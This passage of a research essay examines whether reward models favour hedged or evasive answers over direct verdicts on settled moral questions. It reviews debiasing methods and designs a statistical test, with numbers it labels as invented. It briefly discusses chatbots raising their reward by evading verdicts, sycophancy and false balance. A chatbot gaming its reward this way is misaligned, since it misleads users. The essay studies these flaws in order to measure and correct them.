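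Formatting may have contributed too. In the pair the paper prints in full, the specific answer is ordinary prose and the vague one is a bulleted list, and these reward models strongly favour lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that labellers may also penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove false. That explanation would extend to "probably", but the experiment doesn't test it.

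### How far to trust the human majority

Three votes per pair make a noisy standard. The paper reports an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, after dropping ties and three-way splits. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%. Agreement was 85.7% for vagueness, 80.7% for structure and 77.3% for jargon, but only 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. The option of a tie lowers the chance level a little, but individual votes on sycophancy and length were still close to unpredictable, and a reward model can't match random votes more than half the time. The 40.6% miscalibration for sycophancy is therefore hard to attribute to the reward models.

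Skew rates can also make an accurate reward model look miscalibrated when people disagree about the same pair. Suppose 60% of people prefer the hedged answer in every pair. A reward model that has learned this exactly will score the hedged answer 0.41 higher each time, because the Bradley-Terry formula converts a gap of 0.41 into a 60% chance. Its skew rate will therefore be 100%. The majority of three random voters will favour the hedged answer in only 65% of pairs, so the reward model will show a miscalibration rate of 35% despite being perfectly trained.

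It would be fairer to convert the score differences into probabilities before comparing them with the share of votes. Both would then be 60%, but best-of-n selection would still return the hedged answer every time.

Other evidence suggests that such disagreement is common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues traced most disagreements between labellers to factors such as underspecified tasks and differences in response style, rather than noise. Hedging is partly a matter of style, so a majority vote could hide a stable division between people who like it and people who don't. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a report on more than 100,000 comparisons of chatbots, puts the limit on predicting people's preferences at 66%. That figure comes from different data, but it is a reason not to expect a miscalibration rate near zero.

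People can also be consistent and wrong. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found that an assertive tone strongly biases people's judgements of an answer's factual accuracy. If people choose the direct answer because they mistake confidence for knowledge, a reward model's agreement with them doesn't show that it is right to penalise the hedge.

### What the correct answer warrants

For factual answers, Fein and colleagues proposed an ideal ranking that rewards justified confidence. A similar ranking works for moral questions with a settled answer:

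$$r(V) \ge r(V{+}U) > r(E) > r(W)$$

| Symbol | Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $V$ | Right verdict | "Slavery was wrong." |
| $V{+}U$ | Right verdict with an unneeded hedge | "I think slavery was probably wrong." |
| $E$ | Evasion | "That is for each person to decide." |
| $W$ | Wrong verdict | "Slavery was acceptable." |

The direct and hedged verdicts can tie in the ranking, since it isn't a mistake for a reward model to score an answer the same with or without a harmless "I think". The hedged verdict ranks above the evasion because the reader still learns the answer, and the evasion ranks above the wrong verdict because it at least doesn't endorse slavery.

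In the ranking for moral questions, evasion takes the place that the hedged wrong answer holds in the factual ranking. A reader who sees "I'm not sure, but I think the capital is Lyon" knows to look it up, but "slavery was probably acceptable" offers little comparable benefit. A tester who wants to include the hedged wrong verdict could place it between the evasion and the flat wrong verdict.

The full ranking catches mistakes in both directions. Consider three invented reward models:

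| Reward model | Right verdict | Hedged verdict | Evasion | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

Model A wrongly rewards the hedge. Models B and C penalise it, and a test that compared only hedged with direct verdicts would give each a skew rate of zero. But C scores an evasion above a hedged verdict, so a chatbot that tends to hedge could raise its score by dropping the verdict. On factual questions, the penalties for "I'm not entirely sure" were sometimes large enough to put a correct answer below a wrong one, so this is a realistic worry.

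Using both standards helps a developer decide what to fix. If the reward model scores the hedged answer higher and people choose it too, the model has probably learned the labellers' preferences correctly, and more labels of the same kind won't help. The developer would have to change the labelling instructions or overrule the labellers. If people choose the direct verdict instead, the fault is in the reward model or its training data, and retraining on better pairs could correct it.

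### Useful caveats and disputed questions

One objection to the ranking is that some caveats belong in a correct answer. Asked whether it is wrong to break a promise, a careful person might say, "Yes, usually, though an emergency can justify it." Removing the caveat would make the answer worse. The ranking therefore applies only to unnecessary hedges, and someone has to judge which ones are unnecessary.

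A developer can check whether a preference for caveats is a mistake by testing questions that need a caveat, such as whether it is wrong to break a promise, alongside questions that don't, such as whether slavery is wrong. If a reward model adds 0.5 for caveats on promise-breaking and 0.4 on slavery, it is mostly responding to the wording. If it adds 0.5 on promise-breaking and subtracts 0.1 on slavery, it is rewarding caveats where they are needed, and removing its response to them would do harm.

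The objection that people disagree about which moral questions are settled is harder to answer. A tester can choose questions from an outside list, as Javed and colleagues did with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, or require near-unanimous agreement in a survey. Repeating the analysis with stricter and looser thresholds would show whether the result depends on borderline cases. These methods don't prove that the consensus is correct. Many societies once accepted slavery, and a survey there might have classified its acceptability as settled.

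Surveys of moral opinion can also be unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* that people often answer questions without holding a genuine opinion, or construct one on the spot from cues in the context, and that this is common for the value judgements that matter most in training chatbots. A tester could ask the same people each question again in different words and keep only the questions whose answers stay the same. "Was slavery wrong?" should pass this test easily, while a question about eating meat might not.

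Disagreement about whether a question is settled affects the interpretation of a reward model's scores more than their measurement. Two people who disagree about this can still agree that a hedge raised the score by 0.3 and differ only on whether it should have.

### Retraining, then testing again

Once a mistaken preference has been found, developers can try to train it away. Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation, which adds edited examples to the training data. From data already used to train the reward models, they selected preference pairs in which neither answer showed the unwanted feature. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer in each pair, then trained the reward models to prefer the original chosen answer over the altered rejected one.

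The researchers trained the reward models against each feature separately, and 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature were enough to change the models' preferences considerably. The researchers then repeated the comparison with people.

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.8 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
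| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.1 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The treatment reduced miscalibration most for vagueness, with no noticeable loss of accuracy on RewardBench. Miscalibration rose slightly for sycophancy and structure, but both intervals include zero, so the increases may be noise. The researchers describe them as overcorrection, which is plausible because the reward models had already preferred sycophantic answers less often than people did, and structured ones equally often. Training against those features could therefore move the models away from the human rate.

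A fall in skew can include new disagreements with people, as the results for length show. Skew fell by 15.2 points, but miscalibration fell by only 3.4. If every changed choice went from the longer answer to the shorter one, about 9 points of the changes brought the reward models into line with people and about 6 points took them out of line. For vagueness, the same calculation gives about 26 points of improvement and under 4 points of new disagreement.

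The researchers also trained one set of reward models against length, jargon and vagueness together. Vagueness skew fell from about 61% to 38.5%, a smaller drop than when they targeted vagueness alone. Average accuracy on RewardBench fell by about 0.9%.

This recipe could easily overcorrect if applied to hedging, because every new pair would have the hedge in the losing answer. The reward model might learn to penalize hedges everywhere, including in answers about promise-breaking. Adding pairs in which the winning answer contains a necessary caveat would help it distinguish such caveats from needless hedges. The altered answer also starts out as the rejected one, so it may have other flaws that let the reward model rank the pair correctly without learning anything about the hedge. Pairs made from two versions of the same answer would train the model on the hedge more directly.

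A retest should therefore include settled questions, questions that need a caveat, and the evasions and wrong verdicts from the ranking. None of these should come from the training pairs.

### Editing the reward head instead

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, avoid retraining the reward model by changing only its reward head, the final set of weights that turns the network's internal state into a score. They first train a small separate network to represent seven attributes of answers, then use it to find a direction $C$ in the internal state that varies with each attribute. The edit removes some of the weights' dependence on that direction:

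$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 has the same effect on scores as Fein and colleagues' probe, but $\lambda$ can take other values. Suppose a direction lowers hedged answers' scores by 1.6 points relative to direct ones. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 halves the penalty to 0.8 points, a value of 1 removes it, and a value of 1.5 turns it into a bonus of 0.8 points.

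BiasReducer tries values up to 2 and picks the one that changes scores most without reducing accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than two percentage points. On one dataset it picked 1.5 for length, which goes past neutral and reverses the preference. The procedure could do the same for hedging if overall accuracy stayed within that limit.

BiasReducer then selects which attributes to edit for each new dataset. Its stronger version edits up to four at a time. Across five reward models, that version raised accuracy on three benchmarks of superficial preferences by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. Further training on pairs with edited attributes, an approach similar to counterfactual data augmentation, raised accuracy by 2.0, 4.2 and 3.5 points.

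These gains don't show that the method can fix a preference for hedging. The confidence attribute doesn't cover it, because Liu and colleagues list confidence (certain or assertive language) separately from hedging (cautious or uncertain language). They learned the confidence direction from rewrites that made answers more and less confident, but the hedging direction only from a text-based measure of how existing answers differed, so it could include length or anything else that tends to accompany hedges. They test individual biases on seven benchmark subsets, none of which is about hedging; the closest is about assertiveness.

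BiasReducer also chooses its edits without checking whether a preference is a mistake. It ranks attributes by how strongly scores vary with them and how much each edit would change the scores, without using data on which answers people preferred. If a reward model correctly favours caveats on medical questions, that attribute could rank high on both measures. Liu and colleagues do distinguish appropriate caveats from unnecessary ones when they evaluate chatbots trained with the edited scores. They instruct an LLM judge not to raise an answer's quality rating for "hedging disclaimers", but to treat the removal of appropriate caveats as a fault. The edits don't include this distinction, so a developer who uses them on hedging would need to check the results both on questions that call for caveats and on questions that don't.

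## A complete test on settled moral questions

Limited searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no published test that adds or removes hedges in answers to settled moral questions while keeping the verdict fixed. Such a test may still exist. A few studies are similar enough to help design one.

### The nearest evidence

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a complete answer to short questions. One question was "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" and another asked the same about the worst thing. A good answer to one should usually be a bad answer to the other, but a few tokens scored high on both, including "depends" and "impossible". When the researchers added the two scores, the top token for seven of the ten models was "subjective",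 "impossible", "disputed", "depends" or "debated".

Adding the scores from the two questions favours non-committal words, so this result may not reflect a preference for not committing. "Love" suits only the first question and "war" only the second, while "depends" is tolerable for both. When the researchers asked only about the "greatest" thing ever, no model scored a non-committal word highest. The top word was some form of "love" for eight models and "life" or "freedom" for the others.

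The experiment also doesn't hold the content fixed. "Depends" is an evasion, but for a question with no settled answer it may be the best reply. The words also differ in how common they are, and Christian and colleagues found that most of the models scored common words higher than rare ones.

They searched for longer high-scoring answers with one small reward model by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the score. On the question of the worst thing ever, a search that started from a row of x's produced text describing the matter as "never measurable" and "debated". This text scored 7.52, close to the 7.67 reached from a starting text that already called the question subjective. But the results are barely grammatical, and one includes the phrase "This famous response WINS!", so it is hard to know which words raised the score.

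Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, compared versions of the same answer. They had one language model propose features that a reward model might reward, and other models edit answers to add each feature. They looked for features that the reward model preferred and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not. The reward model was Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard in February 2026.

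They found that when users asked for the assistant's opinion on political events or figures, the reward model gave higher scores to answers that began "As an AI, I provide objective analysis without personal or political bias", but the judge preferred answers without this disclaimer. Fein and colleagues had found that a reward model from the same developer heavily penalised "I'm not entirely sure", so disclaimers and admissions of doubt may well have opposite effects on scores.

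The result doesn't settle the question for moral verdicts. The disclaimer is a statement of impartiality, which is more appropriate on party politics than on slavery. Wang and colleagues also compared each original answer with a single rewrite, so the estimate includes the effect of any polish the editing models added, although the study used three editors to reduce this risk. On the same political questions, the reward model also gave higher scores to answers with triple spaces between words, so a higher score for one exact string may not extend to other wordings.

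The search covered 20 topics, including opinions on moral dilemmas, and none of the features on the final list came from that topic. This is only weak evidence that the reward model neither rewards nor penalizes hedging on moral dilemmas, because the search discards any feature that the judge also favors and can miss features that are rare in the sampled answers. The dilemmas were also everyday disagreements, such as whether it is ethical to break up by text with somebody who tends to yell.

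*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench to test seven reward models and eleven LLM judges for twelve biases, one of which concerns assertive wording. Each pair starts from two different answers, one of which people preferred, so the answers differ in content as well as wording. The paper's illustration pairs a plain true statement with a false one that begins "Undoubtedly". The benchmark measures bias only on pairs that the model ranked correctly before the edit, which is a rule worth copying.

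Training can also make a model more decisive without improving its moral judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and had a small model, Gemma-4 4B, argue each one from five ethical theories. The model wrote eight answers at a time and compared the quality of their arguments in pairs. Answers that won more comparisons earned a higher reward.

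| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous scenarios) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect replies to people asking for advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Replies that accept the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Siding with the narrator whichever side tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Choosing the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

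The trained model graded its own indirectness, but a larger judge also found that indirectness fell, by 10.6 points. The experiment doesn't isolate a penalty for hedges, because the reward came from an LLM judge and the arguments changed along with the wording. It still shows why a test of hedging should include wrong verdicts. Without them, the test couldn't distinguish a reward model that favours any confident answer from one that favours only confident, correct answers.

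De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also gave the untrained model four example answers. Indirect replies fell to 0.1%, but the model called 32 of 587 clear-cut moral scenarios unresolvable, up from 5. A model can therefore sound direct even as it evades settled questions more often.

### Choosing the questions

A test of moral hedging needs other kinds of questions too. With only settled moral questions, a researcher couldn't tell whether a reward model scores hedged answers higher just on moral subjects or on all subjects. The effect of style on scores does vary by topic. Wang and colleagues found that adding a list to an answer raised Skywork-V2-8B's score by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides but by only 0.02 on a broad mix of prompts.

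The bank proposed here has 200 questions of each kind:

| Kind | Example | Rule for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Settled moral | "Was slavery wrong?" | At least 95% of people surveyed give the same verdict, with at least 90% in every political group |
| Contested moral | "Is it wrong to eat meat?" | No verdict gets more than 65% |
| Factual | "Did slavery exist in ancient Rome?" | Standard reference works agree on the answer |

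The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and a researcher should set them before scoring any answers. Each political group has its own requirement because a large overall majority can hide a minority who mostly disagree. A survey of 600 people, with 200 each from the left, centre and right, would measure a 90% agreement rate within a group to within about 4 percentage points. The main analysis excludes questions that fall between settled and contested.

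Existing collections can supply candidate questions. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) separates clear scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, from ambiguous ones. Chatbots tended to agree with human judgement on the clear ones. The human-rights questions from Javed and colleagues could also be used if they pass the survey.

The correct answer should be "yes" for half of the settled questions and "no" for the other half. Otherwise, a reward model's bias toward the word "yes" could affect the results. For example, "Was slavery wrong?" can be paired with "Was it acceptable to own slaves?", for which the direct verdict begins with "no". Phrasing also affects chatbots' answers. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models about proposals in the form "They should" and "They should not", and agreement between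 models fell from 73% to 59% when the proposal was negated.

The test needs political balance even when everybody agrees on the verdicts. Most people on the left and right would agree that it was wrong to bar women from voting and wrong for the Soviet Union to send dissidents to labour camps. But people may associate the first question with the left and the second with the right. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with US opinion surveys and found that the models consistently matched some groups' opinions better than others'.

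A reward model that penalizes a verdict may score it higher when it is hedged. Suppose hedging raises the score by 0.3 on questions associated with one side and lowers it by 0.3 on questions associated with the other. The average effect is zero, although the reward model treats the two sides very differently. Raters from both sides should label which side each question is associated with, and the bank should contain equal numbers of questions for each side so that the researcher can report the results separately.

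Finally, the questions should look like normal chat messages. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models on ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements, by having them rate each item as a reply to the same yes-or-no question. On one part of the collection, the models scored 0.417–0.585, when guessing would score about 0.5. With an instruction that matched the task, they scored 0.693–0.787. An unnatural prompt can therefore make a reward model seem unable to make moral distinctions that it can make.

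### The answers to score

Each question needs a direct verdict, the four kinds of hedged verdict from the slavery example, and direct verdicts padded to the same length as the hedged ones. It also needs an evasion and either a wrong verdict or, if the question is contested, the opposite verdict. On contested questions, half of the direct answers should take one side and half the other.

Each kind of hedge should come in five wordings, so that the result doesn't depend on one phrase. Each question then has 26 answers: one direct, three with different kinds of padding, twenty hedged, one evasive and one wrong. Most differ only in the opening, so a researcher can assemble them by pasting.

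The researcher should pair every answer with two forms of the question, such as "Was slavery wrong?" and "Do you think slavery was wrong?" The second form asks for the chatbot's own view, which makes "As an AI I have no personal views" more relevant. If the disclaimer raises the score only on the second form, the reward model may be responding to the request for an opinion. Testing 26 answers on both forms of 600 questions requires 31,200 scores per reward model.

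Before scoring, raters check the verdicts and the level of hedging. *Clash of Languages* (2026) uses the same five-level hedging scale as *Jagged Judges* and adds an instruction to apply the same criteria in any language, so the check could also work for a version of the test in another language. A balance table should compare the hedged and padded answers. The one in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* includes averages and the share of pairs in which one side is larger. For length in tokens, that share should be close to 50%.

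### Choosing the models and putting scores on one scale

A reasonable first sample would be eight reward models and three LLM judges, chosen from the leading models when the test begins. The reward models should be built on several language models, because eight built on Llama would provide less evidence than eight with a mix of base models. Christian and colleagues found that the underlying model helped explain how reward models ranked words, even after accounting for leaderboard position. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared a Llama model with Gemma models of three sizes, and in every comparison Llama's preferences leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma's towards "Love".

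Raw scores from different reward models aren't comparable. In the "greatest thing" experiment, one model's scores averaged −30.4 with a standard deviation of about 3.5, while another's averaged 0.03 with a standard deviation below 0.04. A difference of 0.1 would be trivial for the first model and large for the second.

To standardise the scores, the researcher collects $K$ normal chatbot answers to each of $Q$ questions and measures how much their scores vary around the average for the same question:

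$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{Q(K-1)}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(r_{qk} - \bar{r}_q\right)^2}$$

Here $r_{qk}$ is the score of answer $k$ to question $q$, and $\bar{r}_q$ is the average score for that question. Subtracting the average removes differences between prompts. Dividing each hedging effect by $s$ expresses it relative to the usual variation between answers, so an effect of 0.1 is small.

LLM judges should compare the two answers in both orders. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that when people had little preference between two human-written arguments, swapping the order changed their small judge's choice in 35.1% of cases and a larger judge's in 16.6%. People will often have just as little preference between two answers that differ only in a hedge. A hedged answer that wins in both orders gets 1 point, one that wins in only one order gets half a point, and one that loses both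 gets zero.

The researcher should also check that each reward model scores the right verdict above the wrong one, and repeat the analysis using only the questions on which it does. This check needs a direct answer worded differently from the one in the main comparison. Reusing that answer to select questions would favour those on which it happened to score high, making hedged answers seem to score lower relative to direct ones than they actually do.

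### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher tests both-sides framing on the 200 settled moral questions with one reward model. Five wordings and two forms of each question give ten pairs of hedged and direct answers per question. The researcher subtracts the direct answer's standardised score from the hedged answer's in each pair, then averages the ten differences to get $d_q$ for each question. For the comparison at equal length, the direct score is the average score of the three padded answers.

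The mean of the 200 values is +0.12 and their standard deviation is 0.60. The standard error is then

$$\text{SE} = \frac{0.60}{\sqrt{200}} = 0.042$$

and the 95% interval runs about 1.97 standard errors either side of the mean, from 0.04 to 0.20. The invented results for both comparisons are:

| Hedged answer compared with | Mean difference | Standard error | 95% interval | Questions on which the hedged answer scores higher |
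|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short direct answer | +0.31 | 0.045 | 0.22 to 0.40 | 138 of 200 (69%) |
| Padded direct answers | +0.12 | 0.042 | 0.04 to 0.20 | 118 of 200 (59%) |

Length accounts for 0.19 of the 0.31-point bonus, and the other 0.12 remains when length is equal. The 59% win rate has a 95% interval of about 52–66%.

The calculation uses 200 questions rather than 2,000 pairs because the ten pairs for one question aren't independent. If a reward model dislikes hedging about slavery, it will probably dislike several wordings of the hedge. Suppose the individual differences have a variance of 0.90, of which 0.30 comes from differences between questions and 0.60 from differences between pairs for the same question. The correct standard error and the one from treating all pairs as independent are

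$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 + 0.60/10}{200}} = 0.042 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.90}{2000}} = 0.021$$

The second figure is half as large as it should be. Using it would shrink the interval to 0.08–0.16 and make the result look much more certain than it is. Even an unlimited number of wordings would only bring the standard error down to 0.039, so adding questions is more effective.

A bootstrap gives an interval without the standard formula. The researcher draws 200 questions at random with replacement, keeps all the pairs for each question drawn, and recalculates the mean. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the means form the interval. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used this method, resampling whole dilemmas.

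The smallest effect that the test would detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% threshold, is about

$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.042 = 0.12$$

An effect of 0.06 would usually go undetected, and detecting it reliably would take about 800 questions. That number depends heavily on the standard deviation, so the researcher should estimate the standard deviation from a pilot with perhaps 30 questions. If it were 0.30 instead of 0.60, 200 questions would be enough.

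### Allowing for many comparisons

Four kinds of hedge and eight reward models make 32 tests on the settled moral questions alone. Even if hedging had no effect, one or two of them would be expected to cross the 5% threshold by chance. The researcher should specify in advance that these 32 tests are the main ones and treat everything else as exploratory.

The Bonferroni correction, which Wang and colleagues used when narrowing down their candidates, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 32 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. The invented effect of +0.12 has a p-value of about 0.005, meaning that a result at least this far from zero would occur about once in 200 tests if there were no effect. It would be significant in a single test but is not significant after the correction. The correction also raises the smallest detectable effect from 0.12 to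 0.17, so detecting an effect of 0.12 would take about 400 questions.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the one at rank $k$ with $0.05k/32$, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. This keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones to about 5%. If the p-value of 0.005 ranked fourth, its threshold would be 0.00625 and it would pass. Benjamini–Hochberg suits surveys of many reward models, while Bonferroni is safer for a claim about one model.

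To compare the effects on two kinds of question, the researcher has to test the difference between them directly. Suppose the effect on factual questions is −0.05, with the same standard error of 0.042. That effect isn't significant and the +0.12 on moral questions is, but this doesn't prove that the two effects differ. The difference is 0.17, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.042^2 + 0.042^2}$, or 0.06. This gives an interval of 0.05 to 0.29, so the effects probably do differ.

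A non-significant result is also not enough to show that an effect has vanished. If the mean at equal length were 0.01, its interval would run from −0.07 to 0.09. This interval would rule out effects larger than 0.1 in either direction, whereas an interval from −0.3 to 0.3 would show only that the sample was too small.

### What the possible results would mean

With these rules in place, the main patterns have fairly clear interpretations, although each needs a further check.

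| Result | Most likely conclusion | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging earns a bonus over the short direct answer, but the bonus vanishes at equal length | The reward model favours longer answers, not hedges. Training could still encourage caveats as a way to add words. | Whether the result is the same for all three kinds of padding |
| Only both-sides framing earns a bonus | The reward model favours signs of balance but not expressions of doubt. On settled questions, this would encourage false balance. | Whether the mildest wordings also earn the bonus, since stronger ones imply that the question is still open |
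| Hedging earns a bonus on moral questions but not on factual ones | The reward model treats moral verdicts as matters of opinion. | Whether the bonus is as large on settled questions as on contested ones. If it is much smaller, the reward model is at least partly distinguishing between them. |
| Every hedge lowers the score on every kind of question | The reward model favours plain, confident wording, so a chatbot's hedging probably comes from another part of its training. | Whether a hedged right verdict scores below an evasion or a wrong verdict, which would be a serious fault |
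| Hedging raises some models' scores and lowers others' | Reward models have no common preference, and an average across them would be misleading. Developers need to test their own. | Whether the models divide according to the language model they were built on or the preference data used to train them |
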